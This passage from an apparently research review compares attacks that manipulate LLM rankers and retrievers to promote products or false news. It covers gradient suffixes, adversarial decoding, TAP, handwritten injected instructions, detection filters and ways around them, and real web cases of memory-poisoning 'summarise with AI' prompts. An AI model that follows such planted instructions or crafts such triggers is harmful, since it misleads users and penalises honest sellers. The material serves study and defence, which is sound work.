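|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.26 | 7.34 | 1.8 |
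| Mistral-7B | 2.79 | 5.54 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.36 | 5.87 | 1.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.57 | 4.34 | 2.2 |

Across all three product types, StealthRank did worse than 5.5 in seven of Xing and colleagues' twelve tests, and STS did worse in all twelve. Xing and colleagues say that the earlier evaluations always put the promoted product last in the list and that this may have biased the results. But Tang and colleagues say they put it last only during the search, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

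The two papers also measure perplexity differently. Tang and colleagues measure the trigger alone, while Xing and colleagues include the product's description, which makes any trigger look more fluent. For example, a 60-token description with a perplexity of 10 and a 30-token trigger with a perplexity of 1,000 have a combined perplexity of 46. STS's triggers for coffee machines on Llama averaged about 2,200 in Tang and colleagues' paper and 151 in Xing and colleagues'. RAF's figures, between 11 and 29, are therefore not comparable with StealthRank's 51 to 110. StealthRank scored between 40 and 96 on Xing and colleagues' measure, so RAF's text was still more fluent.

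Each paper used its own evaluation protocol, a problem that Nimase and colleagues later addressed by testing both methods under the same conditions.

### Adversarial decoding: readable words first, then selection

StealthRank and RAF need gradients from the ranker. In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) wanted to promote documents on retrievers that expose embeddings but not weights. Even with the weights, gradients would be awkward to use, because the retriever and the language model that judges fluency may split text into different tokens.

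Their method, called AdvDecoding in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, uses a beam search. Each document begins with a fixed message. To limit the search to plausible words, a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, proposes the ten most likely next tokens for each of ten partial documents. The program scores the 100 results, keeps the best ten and repeats the process until it has written 30 tokens. The score is the average similarity between the document's embedding and the embeddings of sample queries, which favors tokens that help retrieval, plus a measure of readability.

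For the second part, the program prompts Llama to judge whether the text is readable and compares the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". If these are 21 and 19, the readability score is (21 − 19) / (21 + 19) = 0.05. The program caps this score at 0.05, so once a text reaches the cap, only its similarity to the queries matters. RAF, by contrast, weighs rank against readability at every token.

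Zhang and colleagues check readability directly because low perplexity doesn't guarantee it. BEAST also picks likely tokens, but when they adapted it to retrieval, its documents kept repeating the subject's name in broken sentences. A perplexity filter caught 40% of these documents, and a filter that used GPT-4o to rate readability from 0 to 5 caught 82%. The same filters caught 13% and 0% of the documents made by adversarial decoding. The GPT-4o filter rejected any document rated below 2, including about 3% of ordinary documents.

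Zhang and colleagues checked their readability score by generating texts at several score levels and having GPT-4o and three students rate them. Texts with a score of 0.05 received average ratings of 2.1 from GPT-4o and 3.9 from the students. The search therefore targets text that only just passes the filter, although people find it fairly easy to read.

In the first retrieval experiment, the fixed message was an instruction for the language model to express love or hatred for a subject, such as a well-known brand. For each of ten subjects, Zhang and colleagues added three documents to a standard collection of web passages and tried 20 queries. The table shows how often one of the added documents ranked near the top.

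| Retriever | First | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 18% | 46% | 61% |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 7% | 24% | 41% |
| GTE | 6% | 20% | 36% |

Passages that GPT-4o wrote when asked to mention the subject many times reached Contriever's top ten for only 8% of queries. When a language model was given five documents including an optimised one, its output expressed the requested opinion in 66% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the opinion.

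The second experiment promoted 20 false news articles. Zhang and colleagues used ten queries about each article's topic to search for an ending to the article, then tested that ending on ten other queries. The share of new queries that returned the article in the top ten rose from 8.5% to 39% on Contriever, and from 18% to between 42% and 49% on the other two retrievers.

### How much rank does readability cost?

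Requiring readable text rules out some effective triggers, but it can also make the search easier.

This seems to have happened with RAF. On Llama-3.1-8B, the full method had an average rank of 3.69 and a perplexity of 14. Without the readability loss, perplexity rose to 75 and the average rank worsened to 5.01. Xing and colleagues suggest that the shortlist then changed so much from step to step that the search did not converge easily. With only the readability loss, the average rank was 5.81, so fluent extra text alone does not promote a product.

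Tang and colleagues varied StealthRank's weights when promoting coffee machines on the same model. They also counted how many of the first-place texts from the second half of the search contained a promotional term.

| Version | Average rank | Perplexity | Texts with promotional terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three goals | 1.2 | 72 | 6% |
| Rank only | 1.6 | 60 | 62% |
| More weight on fluency, no word penalty | 1.1 | 59 | 88% |
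| More weight on avoiding promotional words | 1.8 | 115 | 15% |

The differences in rank are too small to mean much, since the full method averaged 1.8 in the paper's main results for the same products and model. The other two columns are more informative. Fluent text that promotes a product tends to use promotional words, and avoiding them raised the perplexity. A heavier penalty did not reduce the number of promotional terms below that of the balanced version.

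In retrieval, scoring triggers for readability lowered their success rate slightly or not at all compared with another beam search. BEAST, which has no readability score, reached Contriever's top ten for 67% of queries, compared with 61% for Zhang and colleagues' method. On GTE-Qwen2-1.5B, both methods reached the top ten for 41% of queries. Both ranked below GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison.

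None of the three methods checks whether the added text is true. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the trigger said that an espresso machine had a 15-bar pump, which its description had not mentioned. The ranker put the machine first and repeated the claim to the customer.

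## 2026: promotion methods compared under one test, and what filters catch

StealthRank and RAF each performed best in the paper that introduced it, but the two papers reported very different results for StealthRank. Nimase and colleagues built GEO-Bench to test promotion methods under the same conditions. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, which means editing your own text so that a search engine or assistant built on a language model shows it more prominently. The benchmark measures how far each method raises an item and how easily a platform could detect the altered text.

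### Fifteen methods, one ranking prompt

Three of the 15 methods (STS, RAF and StealthRank) use gradients from the ranker's weights to find a suffix, a short string added to the end of the item's description. TAP needs only the ranker's replies, which a writing model uses to improve its suffixes. Zero-Shot uses the same writing model to produce a single suffix without feedback. The other ten methods are fixed rewriting styles, such as adding statistics or sounding more authoritative. For these, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole description once in the chosen style, without access to the ranker.

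The test uses 729 items from five collections, including Kumar and Lakkaraju's fictional products and the real products from Pfrommer and colleagues' study. Most of the items are products, but one collection also has books, news articles and web pages. The items are grouped into 83 lists of seven to ten. Each item is the target once, while the others in its list keep their original descriptions.

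A single prompt asks the ranker to put all the items in order from best to worst. The main ranker is Llama-3.1-8B, and the others are Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. For each target, the program shuffles the list into ten orders and records the target's rank in each, first with the original description and then with the altered one. It takes the median rank in both cases and computes the normalised rank gain. If $r_b$ is the rank before the change, $r_a$ the rank after it and $L$ the length of the list, this is

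$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_b - r_a}{L - 1}.$$

An item that rises from eighth to third in a list of ten has a gain of (8 − 3) / 9 = 0.56. Moving from last to first gives 1, and an item that falls has a negative gain.

Every item takes a turn as the target, so a method that put every item first would have an average gain of about 0.5, not 1. An item that already ranks first can't gain anything, and one in the middle can gain only about 0.5. Many earlier studies promoted items that started near the bottom, which had more room to rise.

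Taking the median also means that a trigger must work in many of the list orders to show a gain. Suppose an item ranks eighth in all ten orders, and a trigger moves it to first in four of them. Its mean rank improves from 8 to 5.2, but its median is still 8, so the gain is zero. The median would improve only if the trigger raised the item in at least five orders.

### Gradient searches gained the least

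The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B, with the five collections weighted equally. It includes the six best rewriting styles. LLM Guidance adds a summary written for a language model to the start of the description, and Content Improvement combines all the styles.

| Method | Source of guidance | Average gain | Items moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 items only) | Gradients | 0.013 | 0% |
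| RAF | Gradients | 0.026 | 6% |
| StealthRank | Gradients | 0.031 | 10% |
| Zero-Shot | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| LLM Guidance | Fixed style | 0.079 | 15% |
| Authoritative | Fixed style | 0.083 | 9% |
| Statistics | Fixed style | 0.090 | 10% |
| Citations | Fixed style | 0.098 | 12% |
| Quotes | Fixed style | 0.105 | 15% |
| Content Improvement | Fixed style | 0.125 | 22% |
| TAP | Ranks returned by the ranker | 0.179 | 24% |

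In a list of ten, TAP moved an item up about 1.6 places on average, Content Improvement just over one place, and StealthRank about a quarter of a place. The other four rewriting styles gained at most 0.02. After correction for multiple comparisons, five of the six styles in the table did significantly better than both RAF and StealthRank, but TAP's lead over Content Improvement was not significant.

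The gradient methods did worst despite having full access to the ranker's weights, probably because their triggers transferred poorly to a ranking prompt they were not optimised on. Each gradient search used the prompt that came with its published code, because a seller who had the weights would still not know a platform's prompt. GEO-Bench then tested the suffixes under its own prompt. RAF, for example, had optimised its suffixes to make the model begin a JSON list, while the GEO-Bench prompt asks for a plain numbered list. All three searches shuffled the items, so list order can't explain the poor results.

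TAP was the only method that searched against the deployed prompt, the one the tested ranker uses. It submits drafts to the ranker and gets each one's result under that prompt, without needing to read the prompt itself. Zero-Shot and the rewriting styles had no access to the prompt either, but they weren't optimised on a different prompt, so they had none to overfit to.

Zero-Shot and TAP use the same writing model, and feedback raised the average gain from 0.053 for Zero-Shot to 0.179 for TAP. TAP also had more attempts, scoring 37 drafts per item on average, but it needed the ranks to pick the best one. The feedback was fairly crude, since the program ranked each draft in just two list orders. During the search, 61% of the items reached first place, and 78% of those were still first in the final test with ten new orders. TAP's searches took about 300 GPU hours, compared with about 400 for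 RAF and 430 for StealthRank.

The texts that TAP generated for Llama also worked on the other rankers, with gains of 0.160 on Qwen2.5-14B, 0.187 on Mistral-7B and 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini. None of the three gradient methods gained more than 0.034 on any of the four models. However, all the rankers used the same prompt, so GEO-Bench doesn't show how well TAP's texts would work under a different one. Pfrommer and colleagues' test on Perplexity's model suggests that such texts can still work on a different system.

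The methods ranked in a similar order on all four language models, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. The order was quite different on a cross-encoder, a model that scores each item against the query independently of the competing items. Adding quotations raised items on every language model but lowered them on the cross-encoder. StealthRank had little effect on the language models but gained 0.115 on the cross-encoder, perhaps because its suffixes repeat product words that match the query. In a search system that uses both kinds of model, the same edit could raise an item at one stage and lower it at another.

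### The same texts with a fifth of the gain

Nimase and colleagues also measured how much the choice of evaluation script affects the results. They took suffixes that StealthRank's published program had made for Llama-3.1-8B and scored them on that model twice, once with StealthRank's script and once with GEO-Bench's.

| Collection | StealthRank's script | GEO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pfrommer and colleagues' products | 0.43 | 0.16 |
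| Kumar and Lakkaraju's products, three lists | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's products, four other lists | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Items from a study of advertisements | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Products, books, news and other texts | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The scripts differ in how they word the query, format the list and combine results from different list orders. StealthRank's script also marks conversation turns in Llama-2's format, although the ranker is Llama-3.1. Nimase and colleagues didn't test these differences separately, so it isn't known which matters most. They reran StealthRank's search with the correct markers, but the new suffixes gained only 0.031 on GEO-Bench, so the wrong markers during the search don't explain the low score.

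This experiment shows that the way researchers run the test can make a large difference to the results, so gains from different papers can't be compared directly. It doesn't establish why Tang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues measured such different ranks for StealthRank.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

STS ranks last, but its ranking is less certain than it looks because its published program produced valid suffixes for only one of the five collections, Kumar and Lakkaraju's three lists with 30 products. No method gained more than 0.063 on that collection. RAF gained 0.020 there and TAP 0.050, so STS's gain of 0.013 is closer to the others than the averages suggest.

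RAF's result depends on how the collections are weighted. It gained 0.18 on Pfrommer and colleagues' products, close to the best rewriting styles, but lowered items in two other collections. If every item counts equally, the Pfrommer products make up 55% of the total and RAF's average rises from 0.026 to 0.097. RAF then ranks ahead of Zero-Shot and LLM Guidance but behind TAP and the other five styles in the table.

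All four rankers came out in 2024, and the three open ones have only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so newer or larger rankers may react differently. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, and no method gained more than 0.1 on it. Each gradient search ran only once per item, from a random starting point, though results can vary considerably between runs.

GEO-Bench also doesn't test gradient search on the deployed prompt. Its results therefore show only that full access to the weights helps little when the search uses a different prompt from the deployed one, not that gradients are a poor guide in general.

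Xiyang Hu and Yue Zhao, two of GEO-Bench's authors, also worked on StealthRank, and Hu worked on RAF. This makes the poor results somewhat more credible, because they had no obvious reason to make their own methods look weak and they used the released code.

### Perplexity, keywords and a judge

GEO-Bench tests three filters that a platform could use: a perplexity filter, a keyword filter and an LLM judge. The keyword filter looks for 24 promotional words and 54 promotional phrases, such as "best" and "top choice". The LLM judge, Qwen2.5-14B, assesses whether any part of the description is there to influence a ranking system. Its score is the probability it assigns to answering "Yes".

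Perplexity separated only the gradient suffixes from ordinary text. Nimase and colleagues divided the perplexity of each altered description by that of the original. The ratio averaged 9.0 for STS, 4.3 for StealthRank and 1.6 for RAF. For TAP, Zero-Shot and the six best rewriting styles, it was below 1. Language models tend to write predictable text, so their edits gave the descriptions lower perplexity than the originals people had submitted.

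Nimase and colleagues set the threshold for the judge's score so that the judge flagged 6% of the original descriptions, the same share that the keyword filter flagged. They then replaced every flagged text with the original description and recomputed the average gain. This residual gain is what a seller would keep if the platform undid every edit it caught. TAP appears twice in the table because they also ran it with Qwen2.5-14B as the writing model.

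| Method | Gain without a filter | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 0.013 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 55% | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| Zero-Shot | 0.053 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| TAP, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| TAP, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |
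| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Quotes | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 63% | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Authoritative | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| LLM Guidance | 0.079 | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 |

The judge flagged every suffix from STS and StealthRank, so neither method kept any of its gain. Almost half of RAF's suffixes passed, but on average those didn't improve the item's rank. The judge flagged 31% of Content Improvement's texts, but most of those hadn't promoted the item, so the method kept 86% of its gain.

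The two filters in the table catch different methods. The keyword filter removed nearly all of Content Improvement's gain, because 74% of that method's texts contained a listed term, but it left most of the gain from adding statistics. The judge did the reverse. TAP's writing model was told to avoid promotional words, but 44% of its suffixes still contained one.

A platform could reject any text that either filter flags. With the judge's threshold reset so that the two filters together flagged 10% of the original descriptions, no rewriting style kept a gain above 0.046. TAP with Qwen as the writer kept a gain of 0.081, more than any gradient method had gained without a filter.

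### Why a good separation score can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen altered text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen original. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The judge's AUROC was 0.91 for Content Improvement and 0.83 for LLM Guidance, even though as a filter it caught only 31% and 18% of those texts, respectively.

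An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge scores every altered text 0.5. It scores 90% of the originals 0.1 and the other 10%, which are honest but boastful, 0.9. An altered text outscores a random original 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9. But a threshold low enough to catch the altered texts also flags the boastful 10%. If the platform accepts false alarms on at most 6% of honest texts, it has to set the threshold above 0.9, which catches none of the altered texts.

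The AUROC summarises every possible threshold, including ones that no platform would tolerate. Fixing the false-positive rate, the share of honest texts that the filter flags, gives a better idea of how the filter would work in use. But a threshold that gives the chosen rate on one catalogue may not give it on another. When Nimase and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false positives on four of their collections and applied it to Kumar and Lakkaraju's three lists, the judge flagged 43% of the original descriptions.

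When few listings contain promotion text, most of a filter's alarms can be false, as with the judges used for jailbreaks. Suppose 1% of a platform's listings contain promotion text, and a filter catches 60% of those while flagging 6% of the honest listings. Out of 10,000 listings, it flags 60 manipulated ones and 594 honest ones, so more than 90% of the penalties would fall on honest sellers.

### A filter that looks for arguments

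*SCI-Defense* keeps the false-positive rate lower by giving its judge a more specific task. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, popularity with other buyers, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story or chain of reasoning that leads to choosing the product. Its instructions give examples of ordinary uses that should score low, such as a single safety certification.

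The program computes a weighted average of the five scores. If the highest score, $m$, is at least 0.65, it also computes $0.5 + 0.6(m - 0.65)$ and uses the larger result. It flags the listing if the final score is at least 0.55. A listing that scores 0.8 on attacking competitors and 0 on everything else gets 0.59 and is flagged. One that scores 0.5 on all five devices gets 0.5 and passes. In practice, a single device used forcefully decides the outcome, so the platform can tell the seller which one it was. The program moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking without changing any listing's text.

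The main test used texts from CORE, a promotion method in which a language model keeps revising the text added to an item until the item ranks first or five rounds have passed. The researchers made 1,152 texts for Amazon products and web pages, half imitating step-by-step reasoning and half imitating customer reviews. GPT-4o-mini then ranked each item in a list of about ten. The added text raised the share of items in the top three from 17% to 57%.

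The filter caught 90% of the reasoning texts and 96% of the reviews, while flagging 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 texts that had moved an item into the top three. A perplexity filter set to a similar false-positive rate caught only 3% to 5%. If 1% of listings were manipulated, a little under half of the flagged listings would contain promotion text. That is much better than in the previous example, but the false flags are still a reason to let sellers appeal.

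A simple length check did nearly as well as the judge, catching 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews, because CORE's texts are long. To test whether the judge was only reacting to length, the researchers cut the added text until the listing was no longer than an honest one. The length check then did no better than guessing, while the judge's scores still separated manipulated listings from honest ones. The shortened texts reached the top three only 17.5% to 19% of the time, compared with 51% at full length. Filtering with the judge at its normal threshold hardly reduced that rate further.

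Two simpler defences are to paraphrase every description before ranking or to cut each one to 500 characters. Of 105 successful promotions, paraphrasing blocked 98, while cutting and the filter each blocked 104. But paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three and cutting pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for the filter. Neither of the simpler defences identifies the manipulated listing.

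The filter often misses text that contains no argument. It caught 70% of rewrites that added invented quotations, but only 13% of those that added sources, 3% of those that added statistics and 2% of those that simply sounded authoritative. The judge flagged none of 1,776 suffixes released with StealthRank, while the system's perplexity check caught 22% of them.

GEO-Bench's judge, by contrast, flagged all of StealthRank's suffixes and 74% of the rewrites with added statistics. It had a looser limit on false positives, but its instructions also differed, explicitly mentioning garbled text and appeals aimed at an AI. The instructions therefore strongly affect what a judge catches.

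The two studies also differ on how much rewriting helps. In *SCI-Defense*, 7% to 9% of the Amazon items reached the top three after a single rewrite in one of nine styles, compared with 7% without any change. *SCI-Defense* used GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, which was the hardest to influence in GEO-Bench. It also always put the promoted item last in the input list, whereas GEO-Bench shuffled the order. Either the choice of ranker or the item's position may have contributed to the different results.

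GPT-4o-mini wrote the promotion texts, ranked the items and judged them, so the judge may have found text from its own model unusually easy to recognise. A test with GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results, but that model comes from the same family. *SCI-Defense* also lists the company TopCited.ai among its affiliations and says the system already runs there, so its authors have a commercial interest in the results. Neither this study nor GEO-Bench included a full search against the filter. Ben-Tov and Sharif got past a perplexity filter by adding perplexity to their search objective, and a seller could try the same with a judge.

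### Instructions written by hand

GEO-Bench leaves out one of the simplest ways to promote an item, writing the ranker an instruction in plain words. Yin and colleagues showed how well this can work by testing handwritten instructions on rankers that chose between two passages, picked the best of four, or put four in order. The table shows how often the altered passage came first when the instruction redefined relevance and was placed at the end of the passage.

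| Ranker | Better of two | Best of four | Top of a list of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3% | 71% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 84% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

On the four larger models in the table, handwritten text succeeded far more often than any method in GEO-Bench, where TAP moved 24% of items to first place. The comparison is rough because the rankers, lists and prompts differ. GEO-Bench also instructed TAP's writing model not to address the AI, which made the task harder but kept the text closer to ordinary advertising.

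The instructions tended to work better in short passages. Success rates were highest on a collection whose passages average 50 words and lower on one whose passages average 292. Yin and colleagues suggest that an instruction attracts more of the model's attention when it makes up a larger share of the text. Product descriptions are often short, so this could matter for shopping assistants.

The instructions also harmed users of models other than Llama-3.3-70B. When every irrelevant passage contained an instruction, the average ranking-quality score across 15 models fell from 0.66 to 0.29. This average includes three models that were barely affected, two from the Flan-T5 family and the smallest Gemma-3. The average for the other twelve fell from 0.69 to 0.23, less than half of what the keyword search scored on its own. On 14 of the 15 models, the instructions did more damage at the end of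 a passage than at the start.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that few attackers could do this, since it requires knowing which retrieved passages are irrelevant and being able to edit them all. A seller usually controls one description, so the success rates in the table are more relevant to promotion. The Flan-T5 models kept their ranking quality but couldn't produce a valid list of four, so a platform couldn't simply use them in place of another ranker. The study also didn't test whether a filter would catch the instructions, though a readable command to an AI should be easier to spot than a persuasive sentence.

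### Promotion outside the laboratory

The promotion that companies have documented on the public web is mostly readable instructions. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor.

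The prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt requested a summary but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, and some prompts added whole passages of advertising. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so an instruction saved in those notes could affect recommendations weeks later. In the laboratory tests, the trigger instead sits in an item's description and affects a single ranking.

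Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a software package that adds such buttons to a website. Sellers who used them did not need to run a search or know anything about the model. The report does not say how many people clicked or how often the assistants followed the instructions. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the behaviour no longer worked on Microsoft's Copilot.

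Google looked for hidden instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini assess the matches, and checked the results by hand. They found websites with instructions for AI assistants to favour one business over others, including an elaborate prompt that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. Most of the attempts they saw were unsophisticated. Malicious instructions, such as attempts to steal data or delete files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google counted promotion separately and gave no figure for its growth.

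Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a case of hidden text promoting a fake version of a well-known betting site. The group says the prompts it saw on the web mainly tried to persuade or deceive the model in words.

None of the three reports describes a trigger found by token search. This is weak evidence that nobody uses one, because a scan for familiar phrases would miss a string of word fragments, as well as text like TAP's, which reads as ordinary advertising and contains no instruction. But sellers have little reason to run a gradient search now, because they rarely know the ranking prompt, and a free plugin or a chatbot rewrite costs them almost nothing.
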